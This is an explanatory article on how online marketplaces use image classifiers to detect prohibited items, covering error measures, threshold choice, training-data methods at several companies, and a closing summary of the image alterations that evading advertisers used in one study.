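# Detecting prohibited items in marketplace listings with image classifiers, and how sellers evade them

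## The screening task and its basic terms

An online marketplace is a website or app where independent sellers offer goods to the public. Its operator bans some goods, either because the law forbids their sale or because it does not want them there, and must then find the listings that break the ban. A listing is one offer with its photos, title, description, category, price and seller account. eBay's *Global Transparency Report 2025* (2026) puts the number of live listings on eBay at 2.5 billion. That is too many for people to read, so marketplaces screen listings with software first. This software includes image classifiers, which are models that take a photo and return a score for each class they have learned to recognise, such as "assault rifle".

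Some sellers of banned goods deliberately change their listings so that the classifier misses an item buyers can still recognise. This is called evasion. Because of it, a marketplace needs to know how well its classifier performs on photos from sellers with a reason to fool it, as well as on ordinary photos, and the two results can differ widely.

### What marketplaces prohibit

A prohibited item is a good that the law or the marketplace's own rules bar from sale there, so an object banned on one site may be allowed on another. Amazon describes several grades of restriction in the 2025 risk assessment for its European Union store. Nobody may list firearms, cigarettes or illegal drugs. Sellers may list climbing harnesses or solar eclipse glasses if they supply safety documents, and certain medicines if they are licensed pharmacies. Amazon also bars products that glorify hatred or violence,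 which requires judging what a product means more than what the object is. Other marketplaces have similar lists. eBay blocked or removed 1.8 million wildlife listings in 2025, including ivory.

Only some of these bans suit an image classifier. A photo of a climbing harness cannot show whether the seller holds a test report, and a good counterfeit looks like the genuine product. Even when a ban covers a whole type of object, prohibited items often look like permitted ones. *Image Matters* (Gandhi, Kokkula and colleagues, 2019), an account of screening at the American retailer Walmart, reports that most e-commerce sites allow hunting rifles but not assault rifles. It also counts a toy that resembles an assault rifle as non-compliant. A general gun detector would not work here because it would flag every permitted hunting rifle.

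### The path of one listing

A seller might upload photos of an item titled "hunting rifle" to a site that permits hunting rifles but bans assault rifles.

The first checks usually run before any buyer sees the listing. According to eBay's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for 2024, the company's algorithms evaluate an item while the seller is creating the listing, and can block it outright or flag it for an investigator. Amazon runs more than ten thousand keyword rules, alongside machine-learning models that use data about the product, brand, offer and seller. Photos go through image classifiers. Suppose the assault-rifle classifier gives this listing's photo a middling score.

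The score determines what happens next. Walmart's system, for example, automatically removes an image with a high score and sends one with a lower score to a human reviewer. *Auto Content Moderation in C2C e-Commerce* (Ueta, Nagarajan and Sango, 2020) describes the system at Mercari, a Japanese marketplace for sales between private individuals ("C2C"). Its moderation service hides a suspect item and alerts a moderator, who looks at the whole listing and decides. eBay requires moderators to train in a subject before they judge listings in it, which makes sense for a case like this one, where the decision depends on details of the rifle.

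If no check flags the listing, it goes live, but screening continues. Amazon runs its models continuously against the catalogue and feeds them new information daily, so a listing that passed at first can fail later. People also report listings that the software missed. In 2025, eBay removed 1.6 million listings after reports from ordinary users, and 4.3 million when reports from owners of trademarks and other rights are included. Public authorities have their own reporting channel at eBay, which led to another 21,152 removals.

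If the moderator decides that the rifle breaks the rule, the marketplace removes the listing. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, also requires the marketplace to give the seller a statement of reasons clear and precise enough for the seller to contest the decision. In July 2026 the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2026), told eBay of its preliminary findings that the company had not fully complied with that duty and that its tool for reporting illegal content was hard to reach, particularly on the desktop site. eBay has the right to respond before any final decision.

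The seller can then appeal. Article 20 of the DSA, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's page *Art. 20 DSA*, requires platforms to accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. People who reported a listing have the same right if the platform left it up. Platforms may not settle these complaints by automated means alone. Amazon also offers independent mediation for most disputes that its own staff fail to resolve. Appeals are newer at Etsy, whose *New ways to navigate listing removals* describes a pilot that covered only the site's creativity standards. Etsy promises that all sellers will be able to appeal under most policies by the end of 2026.

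### Why the photo needs checking too

Text is easier to screen than images. Ueta and colleagues note that a team can write keyword rules quickly and use them immediately, but that the rules become hard to manage and miss variant spellings. For example, one brand name can appear in capitals, lower case and two Japanese scripts.

Spelling problems can be fixed, but mismatches between a listing's title and its photo are harder to deal with. Gandhi and colleagues say that permitted products quite commonly carry banned images, such as a music CD with a nude photo on it. A title check misses these listings because the title describes a permitted product. Software that reads text in photos helps in some cases, but a photo of a rifle, for example, usually contains no text.

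A listing for a banned product can also have a harmless photo. No image classifier, however good, can catch such a listing, because the evidence is outside the photo. Marketplaces with enough resources therefore combine the photo with the title, category, brand and price. The photo still deserves particular attention because shoppers often look at it before they read anything.

It is difficult to tell from published figures how much photos add. Mercari's team compared new models with an older, simpler one on a single banned category, measuring the share of alerts that were correct. A model that combined photos with text improved on the old one by 21.2% in a test on past data. A model of a different design, without image features, improved on it by 18.2%. The gap is small, and the models differed in design as well as input, so it is weak evidence for or against the value of photos.

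### Scores, thresholds and errors

The threshold is the score at or above which the marketplace acts on a listing, either by removing it or by sending it to a person for review. The system makes an error when it misses a prohibited item (a false negative) or flags a permitted one (a false positive). Four measures describe how often these errors occur.

- Recall is the share of prohibited listings that the system flags.
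- Precision is the share of flagged listings that are in fact prohibited.
- The false positive rate is the share of permitted listings that the system wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of all listings that are prohibited.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern wrongful flags, but they have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of permitted listings that the system flags, while precision is the share of flagged listings that are prohibited. Because permitted listings far outnumber flagged ones, a system can have a tiny false positive rate and still be wrong about most of what it flags.

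In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 listings are prohibited, so the base rate is 0.1%. The same classifier screens the listings at a low threshold and then at a high one.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Prohibited listings caught | 900 | 700 |
| Prohibited listings missed | 100 | 300 |
| Permitted listings flagged | 9,990 | about 500 |
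| Precision | about 8% | about 58% |

At the low threshold, the system correctly classifies about 99% of permitted listings and 90% of prohibited ones. Eleven out of twelve flags are still mistakes, because the 1% of 999,000 permitted listings it wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of 1,000 prohibited listings it catches. At the high threshold, it catches 200 fewer prohibited listings and wrongly flags about 9,500 fewer permitted ones.

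The general formula, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, is

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose prohibited items make up 2% of listings in one category, say hunting gear, and the classifier keeps its 90% recall and 1% false positive rate. Its precision rises from 8% to about 65%. This is a good reason to set thresholds by category and to distrust any precision figure reported without its base rate. Almost any classifier will look precise on a test set in which half the photos show prohibited items.

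One prohibited listing in a thousand is a plausible rate. Gandhi and colleagues write that reviewers who search without a model's help must look through thousands of images to find one true violation. At such rates, plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless as a measure. In the example above, a system that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, while the low-threshold system, which catches 900 prohibited items, is only 99.0% accurate.

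Small error rates also produce many errors in a large marketplace. A 1% false positive rate across eBay's 2.5 billion listings would produce about 25 million wrongful flags. Amazon reports that in 2024 its staff reviewed an average of 15,000 listing changes a day under its rules on offensive and controversial products. At that pace, 25 million flags would take more than four and a half years to review.

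Better precision can therefore allow wider screening. Etsy said in its *2023 Transparency Report* that its work that year had made its detection systems five times more precise, and in its *2024 Transparency Report* it attributed the doubling of removals in 2023 mainly to improved detection. If Etsy means precision in the technical sense, the figure was at most 20% before the improvement, since precision cannot exceed 100%.

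Recall is the hardest of these numbers to measure because a marketplace cannot count the prohibited listings it never identifies. eBay says that it blocked 98.2% of prohibited listings at the point of creation in 2025, but this figure excludes items that passed every check and that nobody reported, including those whose sellers successfully evaded detection. The rate of appeals, which eBay uses to judge the accuracy of its automated decisions, has the same gap. Sellers contest wrongful removals and reporters can contest a refusal to remove, but a prohibited listing that nobody notices leads to no appeal.

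### Where to put the threshold

The choice between the table's two columns depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let c_FN be the loss from a miss, including harm to the public and any fine on the marketplace, and let c_FP be the loss from a wrongful removal, such as the missed sale and the seller's time. Let p be the probability that a listing is prohibited, and assume that p is calibrated, so that one in ten listings with p = 0.1 is prohibited.

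If the marketplace publishes the listing, its expected cost is p × c_FN. If it blocks the listing, its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Blocking is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), and so the rule is to block when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The standard result from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is that, when correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold for blocking a listing depends only on the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a wrongful removal. If a miss costs nine times as much, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, so the marketplace should block a listing even when it is 90% likely to be innocent. If a miss costs 99 times as much, the threshold falls to 0.01. Under this rule, a marketplace would set a much lower threshold for firearms than for misused "best seller"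 badges.

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a wrongful removal, and every flagged listing is removed, the high threshold in the table produces 300 × 9 + 500, or about 3,200 units of harm, where one unit is the harm of a wrongful removal. The low threshold, which has 90% recall, produces 100 × 9 + 9,990, or 10,890 units. That is worse than publishing everything unchecked, which would produce 9,000, because the average flagged listing has an 8% chance of being prohibited and removal reduces total harm only above 10%. The low threshold is better than the high one only if a miss does more than about 47 times as much harm as a wrongful removal. That seems plausible for a working assault rifle, but probably not for a toy that looks like one.

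The rule requires a true probability, and a classifier's raw score often isn't one. Developers tend to train on sets with a much higher share of prohibited items than the live catalogue, because otherwise the model would have few to learn from. Suppose half the training photos showed prohibited items and the scores are calibrated for that mix. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is prohibited. In a catalogue where one listing in a thousand is prohibited, those odds shrink by a factor of 999 and the true probability is a little under 1%, so anyone who removed listings because they read the score as a 90% probability would almost always be wrong.

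One can also account for the costs by changing the proportion of permitted examples in the training set. Elkan proved how large the change must be, but argued that it has little effect on classifiers produced by standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. That argument may not apply to image classifiers, which are neural networks, but moving the threshold is simpler in any case and needs no retraining.

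Many systems use two thresholds because human review gives them a third option besides publishing and blocking. If a review costs c_R and the reviewer is always right, review has a lower expected cost than publishing when p is above c_R / c_FN, and a lower expected cost than automatic removal when p is below 1 − c_R / c_FP. If a miss costs 9 units, a wrongful removal 1 and a review 0.2, the marketplace should publish listings with p below about 0.02, automatically remove those above 0.8, and send the rest to a reviewer. The hunting rifle with the middling score would go to review. If a review cost 0.9 units or more, the review band would disappear and the single threshold of 0.1 would return.

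Reviewers make mistakes. Their number is also limited, so in practice the lower threshold often depends on how many are working. At Mercari, moderators set a daily limit, K, on the number of alerts for each kind of violation. The team judges its models by precision at K, the share of the K highest-scoring listings that break the rule. This measure is sensible when staff time is limited, but it is a poor guide to recall because prohibited listings ranked below the top K go unreviewed and don't affect it.

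### What an evading seller needs

Many violations are unintentional. Ueta and colleagues describe sellers who break Mercari's rules without meaning to, and Amazon says that a seller may not know about a legal requirement. Someone who doesn't know that an item is banned has no reason to disguise it, so the classifier receives an ordinary photo.

An evading seller wants the listing to score below the lowest threshold that triggers any action. A listing that only gets under the threshold for automatic removal still goes to a reviewer, and a disguise that causes a model to misclassify the item may be obvious to a person. The seller also has to pass the checks on the text and the account, and the listing has to stay up long enough to sell, while any user can report it. A seller who is caught can lose the account as well as the listing. eBay suspended more than 55,000 accounts in 2025 for selling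 prohibited items or infringing intellectual property.

The main limit on evasion is that the seller needs a buyer. A low classifier score helps the seller only if someone finds the listing, recognises the item and buys it. If a seller blurs a photo until nobody can tell what it shows, the classifier will miss the item, but customers won't recognise it either. The change can be large or obvious, since buyers may not mind an odd-looking picture, but they must still be able to recognise the item.

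If a buyer can tell what is for sale, some evidence of it remains in or around the listing, and the marketplace can look for that evidence. It need not be in the photo, and a buyer who is looking for a banned item may need less of a hint than a reviewer who is not. Sellers who make the item easier to recognize reach more buyers but run a greater risk of detection.

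## How marketplaces build the image classifier

A classifier needs examples to learn from, but a marketplace usually has very few photos of the items it bans, so much of the work goes into finding and labelling images. Walmart's system is well documented. Gandhi, Kokkula and colleagues describe it most fully in *Scalable Detection of Offensive and Non-compliant Content / Logo in Product Images*, an expanded version of the 2019 paper *Image Matters*. The models it describes are several generations old, but other marketplaces have had to solve the same data problems.

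### From a handful of photos to a training set

At Walmart, the first example of a new kind of violation usually came from a customer's report, and similar pictures from the internet added a few dozen more at best. Engineers often enlarge a small set of images by augmentation, which means adding flipped, rotated or recoloured copies. Walmart's team tried this but found it insufficient with so few originals, because altered copies of a rifle photo all show the same rifle.

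The team then searched Walmart's own catalogue using a neural network the company already had for sorting products into categories. Such a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar-looking images get similar lists. The team stored embeddings for millions of catalogue images, looked up the nearest neighbours of each known violation and reviewed the top results by hand.

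Some of those results were permitted products, which the team added to the training set as negatives. A search with a nude photo, for example, often returned lingerie models. These near-misses matter because a classifier learns only the distinctions it needs to separate its training examples. If every negative showed a lamp or a shoe, a model could identify assault rifles by their long barrels, and it would then wrongly flag hunting rifles.

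Visual search did not work for logos, or for badges such as "best seller" that Walmart bars sellers from awarding themselves. These fill only a small part of a photo, and the embedding mostly describes the main object, so a search with a branded hat returns other hats rather than other products with the same brand. The team instead made its own examples by cropping logos tightly, randomly scaling, rotating or distorting them, and pasting them onto clean product photos. About 100,000 permitted images, sampled from every product category, yielded 100,000 synthetic positives for each type of logo. The team also pasted on permitted logos that resembled banned ones, which helped to reduce false positives. Because the software placed each logo, nobody had to mark its exact location by hand.

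The team divided the logos into training and test groups before pasting them, so that a model could not score well by memorising particular logos. However, a pasted logo may still be easier to find than a real one that is creased, shaded or wrapped around a box, so a good score on synthetic images is weaker evidence than the same score on photos that sellers uploaded.

### Choosing which images people label

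Walmart's third source of training data was human review of a rough model's guesses. The team ran simple early models, and in some cases commercial classifiers, on thousands of catalogue images. These models had low precision and only moderate recall. Reviewers checked the highest-scoring images, going as far down the list as the labelling budget allowed.

Having reviewers label images that a rough model has already flagged saves a lot of labour when violations are rare. If one image in a thousand is a violation, a reviewer finds about one in 1,000 random images, but about 50 in 1,000 images flagged by a model with 5% precision.

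Zhuanzhuan, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, by contrast had plenty of permitted images but needed to label about 200,000 of them to reduce false alarms enough. Its engineers therefore switched to active learning, in which the model's scores determine which images people label next. Zhuanzhuan's *Designing a Scalable Image Classification System for Prohibited Item Detection* describes the process. Annotators first label about 10,000 permitted images and many prohibited ones, and the engineers train a classifier on them. The engineers then run the classifier on unlabelled images and select those with scores near 0.5, where the model is least certain. Annotators label that batch, the engineers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough.

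With this method, about 20,000 permitted images were enough. It is plausible that fewer images would suffice, since a model that already scores a sofa at 0.01 for "weapon" learns little from another sofa. But Zhuanzhuan doesn't report precision or recall for the classifiers trained on the two sets, so it is unclear whether the smaller set produced an equally good classifier.

Mercari's moderators produce labels as part of their normal work. Ueta and colleagues treat items that moderators deleted as positives and the rest as negatives. These labels require no extra work and stay current, but they are imperfect. Mercari's *Auto Content Moderation for Trust & Safety* lists noisy labels and unlabelled data among the problems the company's developers are still working on.

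In all three methods, few people label images that the current model confidently scores as harmless. Walmart's reviewers look at images with high scores, Zhuanzhuan's annotators look at those with middling scores, and Mercari's moderators mostly see listings that a rule, a model or a user has already flagged. A prohibited item with a low score therefore stays out of the training set or, at Mercari, can enter it as a negative example because nobody deleted the listing. Sellers who try to evade detection aim for such low scores. User reports find some of these listings, and random checks of low-scoring images would too, but reviewers would again have to look at thousands of images to find a single violation.

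### Three kinds of model

Walmart never had enough images of a banned item to train a large network from scratch, so all of its approaches start with a network that has already learned general visual features from another task.

The easiest option to train is a simple classifier on top of existing embeddings. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It trains quickly on little data, but it can use only the information already in the embedding, which is why Walmart did not use it for logos.

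Another option is fine-tuning, which means retraining part of the network itself. Walmart used two standard networks, ResNet50 and Inception-v3, already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photos. The team replaced the final classification layer and retrained the last few layers on its own images. The network can then learn features that matter for a particular ban, but it still returns a single answer for the whole image.

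An object detector also locates the item in the image. It draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a label and a score. Walmart used the highest-scoring box to decide how to handle the image. The team chose a detector called Faster R-CNN for small objects such as logos, and YOLOv3, which is faster, for larger objects. Detectors need training images with boxes drawn on them, which makes labelling more expensive, but a reviewer can then see which part of the photo triggered the flag.

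| Problem | Models that Walmart compared | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | All three kinds | Object detector |
| Weapons | Classifier on embeddings, fine-tuned network | Fine-tuned network |
| Logos | Fine-tuned network, object detector | Object detector |

The result for weapons is the least informative. According to this comparison, the team tried no object detector for weapons, but elsewhere the paper lists assault rifles among the objects the team trained YOLOv3 to detect. The paper gives detailed results only for nudity and "best seller" logos and describes the others as similar, so it is unknown how well Walmart's system separated assault rifles from hunting rifles.

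A small experiment shows why detectors worked better for logos. A fine-tuned network recognised a "Made in USA" logo in one product image but missed a different version in another. The team suspected that the network could not handle variants of the logo, so it made an image containing the exact version that the network had already recognised. The network missed that one too. It had apparently relied mainly on the product in the picture rather than the logo. Correcting this with more data would have required a training set about as large and varied as the catalogue, so the team switched to a detector, whose training includes the position of the logo.

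To compare models, the paper uses the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Five older methods match a known logo's shapes or distinctive points against the photo. The best of them had an F1 of about 38% on "best seller" logos, because it made no false alarms on the test set but found only 23.6% of the logos. The other four had F1 scores between roughly 8% and 20%. Neural networks did much better, and Faster R-CNN had twice the F1 of the fine-tuned networks at a score threshold of 0.85. Comparing models at one threshold can mislead, because the same score may not mean the same thing in each model. Still, the gap is large, and the logo experiment gives a good reason to expect it.

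To detect nudity, Walmart started with a commercial service. The service had been trained on images unlike those in Walmart's catalogue, and it produced many false positives. Its best F1 score was below 25%, even after the team set a separate threshold for each product category. The team then published its own models' results only as gains over this baseline, without absolute figures.

| Model for nudity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
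|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on embeddings | +30 | +34.5 | +14 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet50 | +32 | +40 | +35.5 |
| Fine-tuned Inception-v3 | +51 | +49 | +49.5 |
| Object detector (YOLOv3) | +55 | +67 | +54 |

These gains are inconsistent. If precision and recall both rise by at least 30, F1 must also rise by at least 30, whether the numbers are percentage points or percentages, but in the first row it rises by only 14. The models are in the same order in every column, so the ranking is probably sound, but the sizes of the gains are unreliable.

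The amount of training data is also uncertain. In their 2019 version, Gandhi and colleagues say reviewers drew boxes on about 5,000 images, roughly 40% of them positive, but in the later version they report about 5,000 positive images. Either way, a few thousand well-chosen photos were enough to improve greatly on a commercial product. The team concluded that the quality and quantity of the data mattered more than the choice of model.

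### Sending each photo to the right detector

Walmart's system handled hundreds of thousands of images a day, so running every specialist model on every photo would have been too slow and expensive. The team used the fact that most violations cluster in certain kinds of product. Assault rifles tend to turn up among hunting gear, toys and books, and nudity among paintings, posters and CDs.

A fast, general classifier first sorts each photo into a broad type, such as person, book or toy. Photos of each type then go to one or more slower detectors. For example, a photo of a toy goes to the weapon detector and a photo of a person goes to the nudity detector. Photos that fit none of the relevant types go into a group called "rest". Logos can appear on any product, so the logo detector runs without this sorting step.

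The weak point is the "rest" group, because no nudity or weapon detector examines the photos in it. A rifle photo that the first classifier puts there passes this part of the screening, however good the weapon detector is. The recall of the whole system is the product of two shares:

overall recall = share of prohibited photos sent to the right detector × recall of that detector

If the first stage sends 95% of rifle photos to the weapon detector, and the detector catches 90% of the photos it receives, the system catches 85.5%. With a perfect detector, it would catch 95%. Walmart's paper gives no error rate for the first stage, so the share of prohibited items that stage misses is unknown. A marketplace could estimate its own miss rate by running the specialist detectors on a random sample of the "rest" group.

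One advantage of this design over routing by category is that a seller cannot change the route merely by filing the listing under a different category, because the route depends on the contents of the photo.

### One model for each ban

Zhuanzhuan's list of banned goods covers dozens of types, including cash, weapons and cigarettes, and its product teams can add another at any time. When the company used a single model for all types, each addition meant relabelling about 200,000 old images, and improving detection of cigarettes could worsen detection of weapons. The company replaced that model with a set of small binary classifiers, one for each type of item. At screening time they run together as one large model but share no learned parameters, so engineers can retrain one without affecting the rest.

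EfficientNet-B0, a small network, performed as well as or better than the older and much larger InceptionResNetV2. Zhuanzhuan attributes this to each classifier having only one class to recognise. Running time, which the company measured on batches of five images with a single graphics processor, limits how many classifiers can be combined.

| Model | Time per batch | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One InceptionResNetV2 for all classes | 115 ms | 219 MB |
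| 12 small classifiers | 132 ms | 198 MB |
| 20 small classifiers | 208 ms | 330 MB |
| 40 small classifiers | 484 ms | 659 MB |

Zhuanzhuan aims to keep each check under 200 milliseconds, so it uses at most 20 classifiers, although it measured slightly more than 200 milliseconds with 20. A marketplace with 40 types of banned items would need more hardware, a slower check or routing like Walmart's.

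The false alarms from separate classifiers also add up. If each of 20 classifiers wrongly flags 0.05% of permitted listings, and they seldom flag the same ones, together they wrongly flag about 1%. Every new ban therefore requires either stricter thresholds or more reviewers.

Mercari also uses separate models for different violations. Ueta and colleagues report more than 15 models in production, and they found it hard to improve results for one violation inside a shared model. They chose the type of model by the amount of data. For violations with few examples, they used decision trees without image features, while larger datasets let them use a neural network that combined photos and text. A ban that is new or rarely broken may therefore have no image classifier.

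### Reading the photo with the text

A listing's photo and text can each be harmless alone but break a rule together. Mercari's *When One Model Isn’t Enough*, which describes adult-content screening for the company's business sellers, gives the example of lingerie on a mannequin. The photo is ordinary, but a sexually suggestive description changes what the listing offers. The text can also clear a photo that looks like a violation, such as an explicit DVD cover that the description identifies as a sealed commercial film. Separate classifiers for photos and text cannot learn these interactions, so several marketplaces train one model on both.

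Etsy has combined text and image recognition since at least 2022, when it built a classifier for mature content, according to its *2022 Transparency Report*. An Etsy engineering post describes a broader system for detecting policy violations. According to thenote.app's summary of the post, *Machine Learning in Content Moderation at Etsy*, one encoder processes the listing's text and another its images, and the model has a "neutral" class for listings that break no rule. Without this class, a model that had to assign every listing to a type of violation would misclassify an ordinary scarf.

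Another summary of the post, *machine learning in content moderation at etsy*, adds that the training data consist of confirmed violations, near-misses and random permitted listings. Etsy also splits its data by date, so that it tests models on listings newer than those in the training set. A random split would make the test easier, because near-copies of the same listing could appear in both the training and test sets.

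Etsy credits its machine-learning tools with more than 100,000 removals in one year, in a post quoted in EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Polices Its Site with AI*. That is about one removal for every thousand of the site's 100 million listings. The count alone doesn't show the tools' recall or precision, and EcommerceBytes also reports that sellers worry about wrongful removals.

#### Focal loss

Etsy's model has to learn from data in which permitted listings far outnumber violations, and for this it uses focal loss. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. The usual one for classifiers is −log p, where p here is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Focal loss multiplies this penalty by a weight:

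focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

γ (gamma) controls how quickly the weight falls as the model becomes more confident of the right answer. If γ is 0, the weight is always 1, which gives the usual loss. If γ is 2, the weight is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 at p = 0.5 and (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 at p = 0.9.

Suppose a batch contains 999 permitted listings that the model classifies correctly with p = 0.9, and one prohibited listing that it gets badly wrong, with p = 0.1. Using natural logarithms, each permitted listing has an ordinary loss of about 0.105, for a total of 105. The prohibited listing adds 2.3, or 2% of the batch's loss. With γ = 2, the permitted listings together contribute only about 1.05 and the prohibited one about 1.87, so the prohibited listing's share rises to 64% and it has much more influence on training.

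Focal loss has two drawbacks. It gives extra weight to mislabelled listings, because they look like hard cases. It also tends to pull the model's scores away from 0 and 1, so a marketplace would have to convert them back into true probabilities before using them to weigh the downsides of removing a listing.

#### How much the photo contributes

Mercari measured the balance between photo and text in one banned category, which it did not name. Kengo (2019), in *Multimodal Information Fusion for Prohibited Items Detection*, compared several ways to combine the two. The simplest joins the image numbers and the text numbers into one long list. Another, the Gated Multimodal Unit, learns how much to rely on each input for each listing:

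combined feature = z × image feature + (1 − z) × text feature

Here z is a weight between 0 and 1 that the network computes separately for each feature. The test measure was average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Joining the lists gave 0.824 and the gated unit gave 0.863. Keeping the larger of the two values for each feature did as well as the gated unit.

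The gated unit put about 92% of its weight on the text and 8% on the image, so in that category, at least, the photo added little on average. The weights varied between listings, and images counted for more when an item had a certain attribute that affects how the photos look, which Kengo does not name. The average can also hide the cases that matter most, where a seller writes an innocent description of a prohibited item. The photo may then be the only useful evidence, and a model that learned mostly from honest descriptions may give it too little weight.

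Mercari's newer adult-content model uses cross-attention, a technique that lets the features of each input influence how the network processes the other. This worked better than simply joining the features, particularly on ambiguous listings, but was slower. Mercari chose a small image network because it has to process every listing and larger ones gave only marginal gains. If a listing has several photos, the system averages their embeddings. Mercari acknowledges that nine clean photos can dilute the signal from one that breaks the rules, but found that averaging worked adequately after it tuned the threshold.

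The company also tried dividing adult content into finer classes, such as partial nudity and suggestive content, but overall detection did not improve. Annotators often disagreed about which class a product belonged to, so the labels were inconsistent and the model's predictions were unstable. A similar problem could affect any ban with a vague boundary, such as one on toys that resemble assault rifles.

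Some recent systems take the platform's rule as an input. *WeMM-Ecom* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of vision-language models, which read images and text together and answer in text, for shopping on the Chinese app WeChat. Training examples for listing review include the photos, title and product data, along with the platform rule and the correct decision. Such a model may need less retraining when a rule changes. The models handle more than 40 e-commerce tasks, including spotting restricted goods, and already process very large volumes on WeChat. Their good overall scores are weak evidence of how well they find banned items, because the scores cover many other tasks, including product search.

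### Testing a model before release

Mercari tests a new model twice. The first test is offline and compares the new model with the production model on the same past items. According to Ueta and colleagues, these are the items that the production model ranked highest. Moderators have already judged them, so the test is quick and needs no new reviews. But the test largely misses any improvement in finding violations that the production model ranked low.

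The second test is online and avoids this problem. Both models screen the same live listings, and each may send moderators half of the daily alert quota. After a set period, the team keeps the model with the larger share of correct alerts. A conventional A/B test could have taken several months to collect enough cases for statistical significance.

The model that combined photos and text performed 23.2% better online, close to its 21.2% gain offline. This suggests that the offline test predicted online performance fairly well in this case, though the figures cover only one banned category. Mercari never released the model without image features, so there is no live comparison of the two.

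Ueta and colleagues report that for every 100 violations Mercari's keyword and other rules found, its machine-learning models found about 554 more. This is a large gain, but recall is unknown because the figure counts only violations the system found. The figure also includes models without image features, so it does not measure how much photos helped.

The published precision and recall figures for the adult-content system come from a test on 405 products labelled by people. Mercari compared its own model with an outside service and with a combination of the two that flags a product if either one does.

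| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Outside service | 92.4% | About 53% |
| Mercari's own model | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| Both together | Slightly lower | 87.9% |

The exact percentages are consistent with a test set containing 116 adult products, of which the outside service caught 61, Mercari's model caught 100 and the two combined caught 102. Mercari argues that the systems have complementary strengths. They may, but the outside service added only two products to what Mercari's model caught, which is weak evidence. Mercari's stronger argument for using both is that if one fails or needs maintenance, the other keeps screening.

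Adult products make up 29% of this test set, far more than one would expect in ordinary listings. Mercari's model wrongly flagged 26 of the 289 permitted products, a false positive rate of 9%. At that rate, if only 1% of live listings were adult content, precision would fall from 79% to about 9%. The live system may do better, since test sets often contain unusually many difficult cases. Mercari accepts some loss of precision because a wrongly flagged item goes to human review, while a miss exposes buyers to the content.

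### Photos from another source

A classifier can learn incidental features of its training photos, such as a plain background or a particular camera, and then be less accurate on photos from other sources. Walmart tested its nudity detector on a research collection of video frames, about 6,400 from pornographic films and 10,400 from other videos. The team first relabeled the set, because about 15% of the pornographic frames contained no nudity and some of the other frames showed bare bodies in casual settings. The detector then correctly classified 95.4% of the nude frames and 98.8% of the rest.

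This is a good result on unfamiliar images, though explicit film frames may be easier to classify than the paintings and CD covers in a shop's catalogue. At these error rates, if one image in a thousand contained nudity, about 7% of flags would be correct.

Ivory is hard to identify because it closely resembles other materials. eBay bans it but allows bone from other animals, so a seller can describe ivory as bone and pass a text check. *Automated identification of ivory carvings using machine learning* (Tamosiunas, Mozzon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that tells the two apart in photos. It labels each part of the image as ivory, non-ivory or background, then averages the result over the object. If the average is close to the midpoint between ivory and non-ivory, the model returns "uncertain". One useful clue is the fine cross-hatching, called Schreger lines, visible in some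 cuts of ivory.

The researchers trained and tuned the model on 410 images. They took most of these themselves or received them from a university collection, but 123 came from Wikimedia Commons, a public archive. All 131 test images also came from Wikimedia, so the test only partly measures how well the model handles images from a new source. The best version had an AUC of 0.81, meaning it would score a random ivory photo above a random bone photo about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With so few test images, sampling error alone could plausibly move the AUC by about 0.07 in either direction.

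The model classified 90% to 95% of the object pixels correctly on the training images. The test AUC of 0.81 measures something different, so the size of any drop in performance on the new photos is unclear. A model with that AUC could help an investigator decide which adverts to look at first, but it would be a poor basis for automatic removal because it ranks a bone carving as more likely to be ivory than a real ivory one in about a fifth of pairs.

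Marketplace photos would probably be even harder to classify. Tamosiunas and colleagues note that professionals took most of the pictures they used, while sellers often use poor lighting and odd framing, and some try to hide what they are selling. The researchers estimate that a working system would need at least 10,000 marketplace images, including deliberately misleading ones.

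## How sellers alter listings to escape detection

Deliberately misleading photos of the kind the ivory researchers wanted for training are hard to collect, because a platform's own software has usually missed the best ones. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) found a way to gather thousands of altered pornographic images that advertisers had posted on two Chinese social media sites, mostly to promote sex apps and videos. These weren't product listings, but like sellers of banned goods, the advertisers needed software to miss the content while customers still recognised it.

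### Altered pictures from real advertisements

The researchers downloaded 4.04 million images in 2018 from Baidu Tieba, a forum site, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service. An advertisement needs contact details, so their search tool kept only images with text or a QR code. An advertisement also has to leave some of the sexual content visible, so the tool located each person in the image and ran a classifier on that region alone, which excluded much of the added clutter. The researchers then ran the remaining images through four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the 4,353 that at least one detector missed, about one in 930 of the images downloaded.

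| Change to the picture | Share of pictures | Why it hinders a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% | False edges hide the real ones |
| Covering a part | 34.8% | The most telling region is missing |
| Rotation | 24.9% | Training photos may not include that view |
| Blur | 19.0% | Edges become weaker |
| Changed colours | 3.7% | Cues such as skin colour disappear |
| Overlaid texture | 3.0% | A new pattern competes with the outline |
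| Transparency or overlap | 1.0% | Contrast falls |
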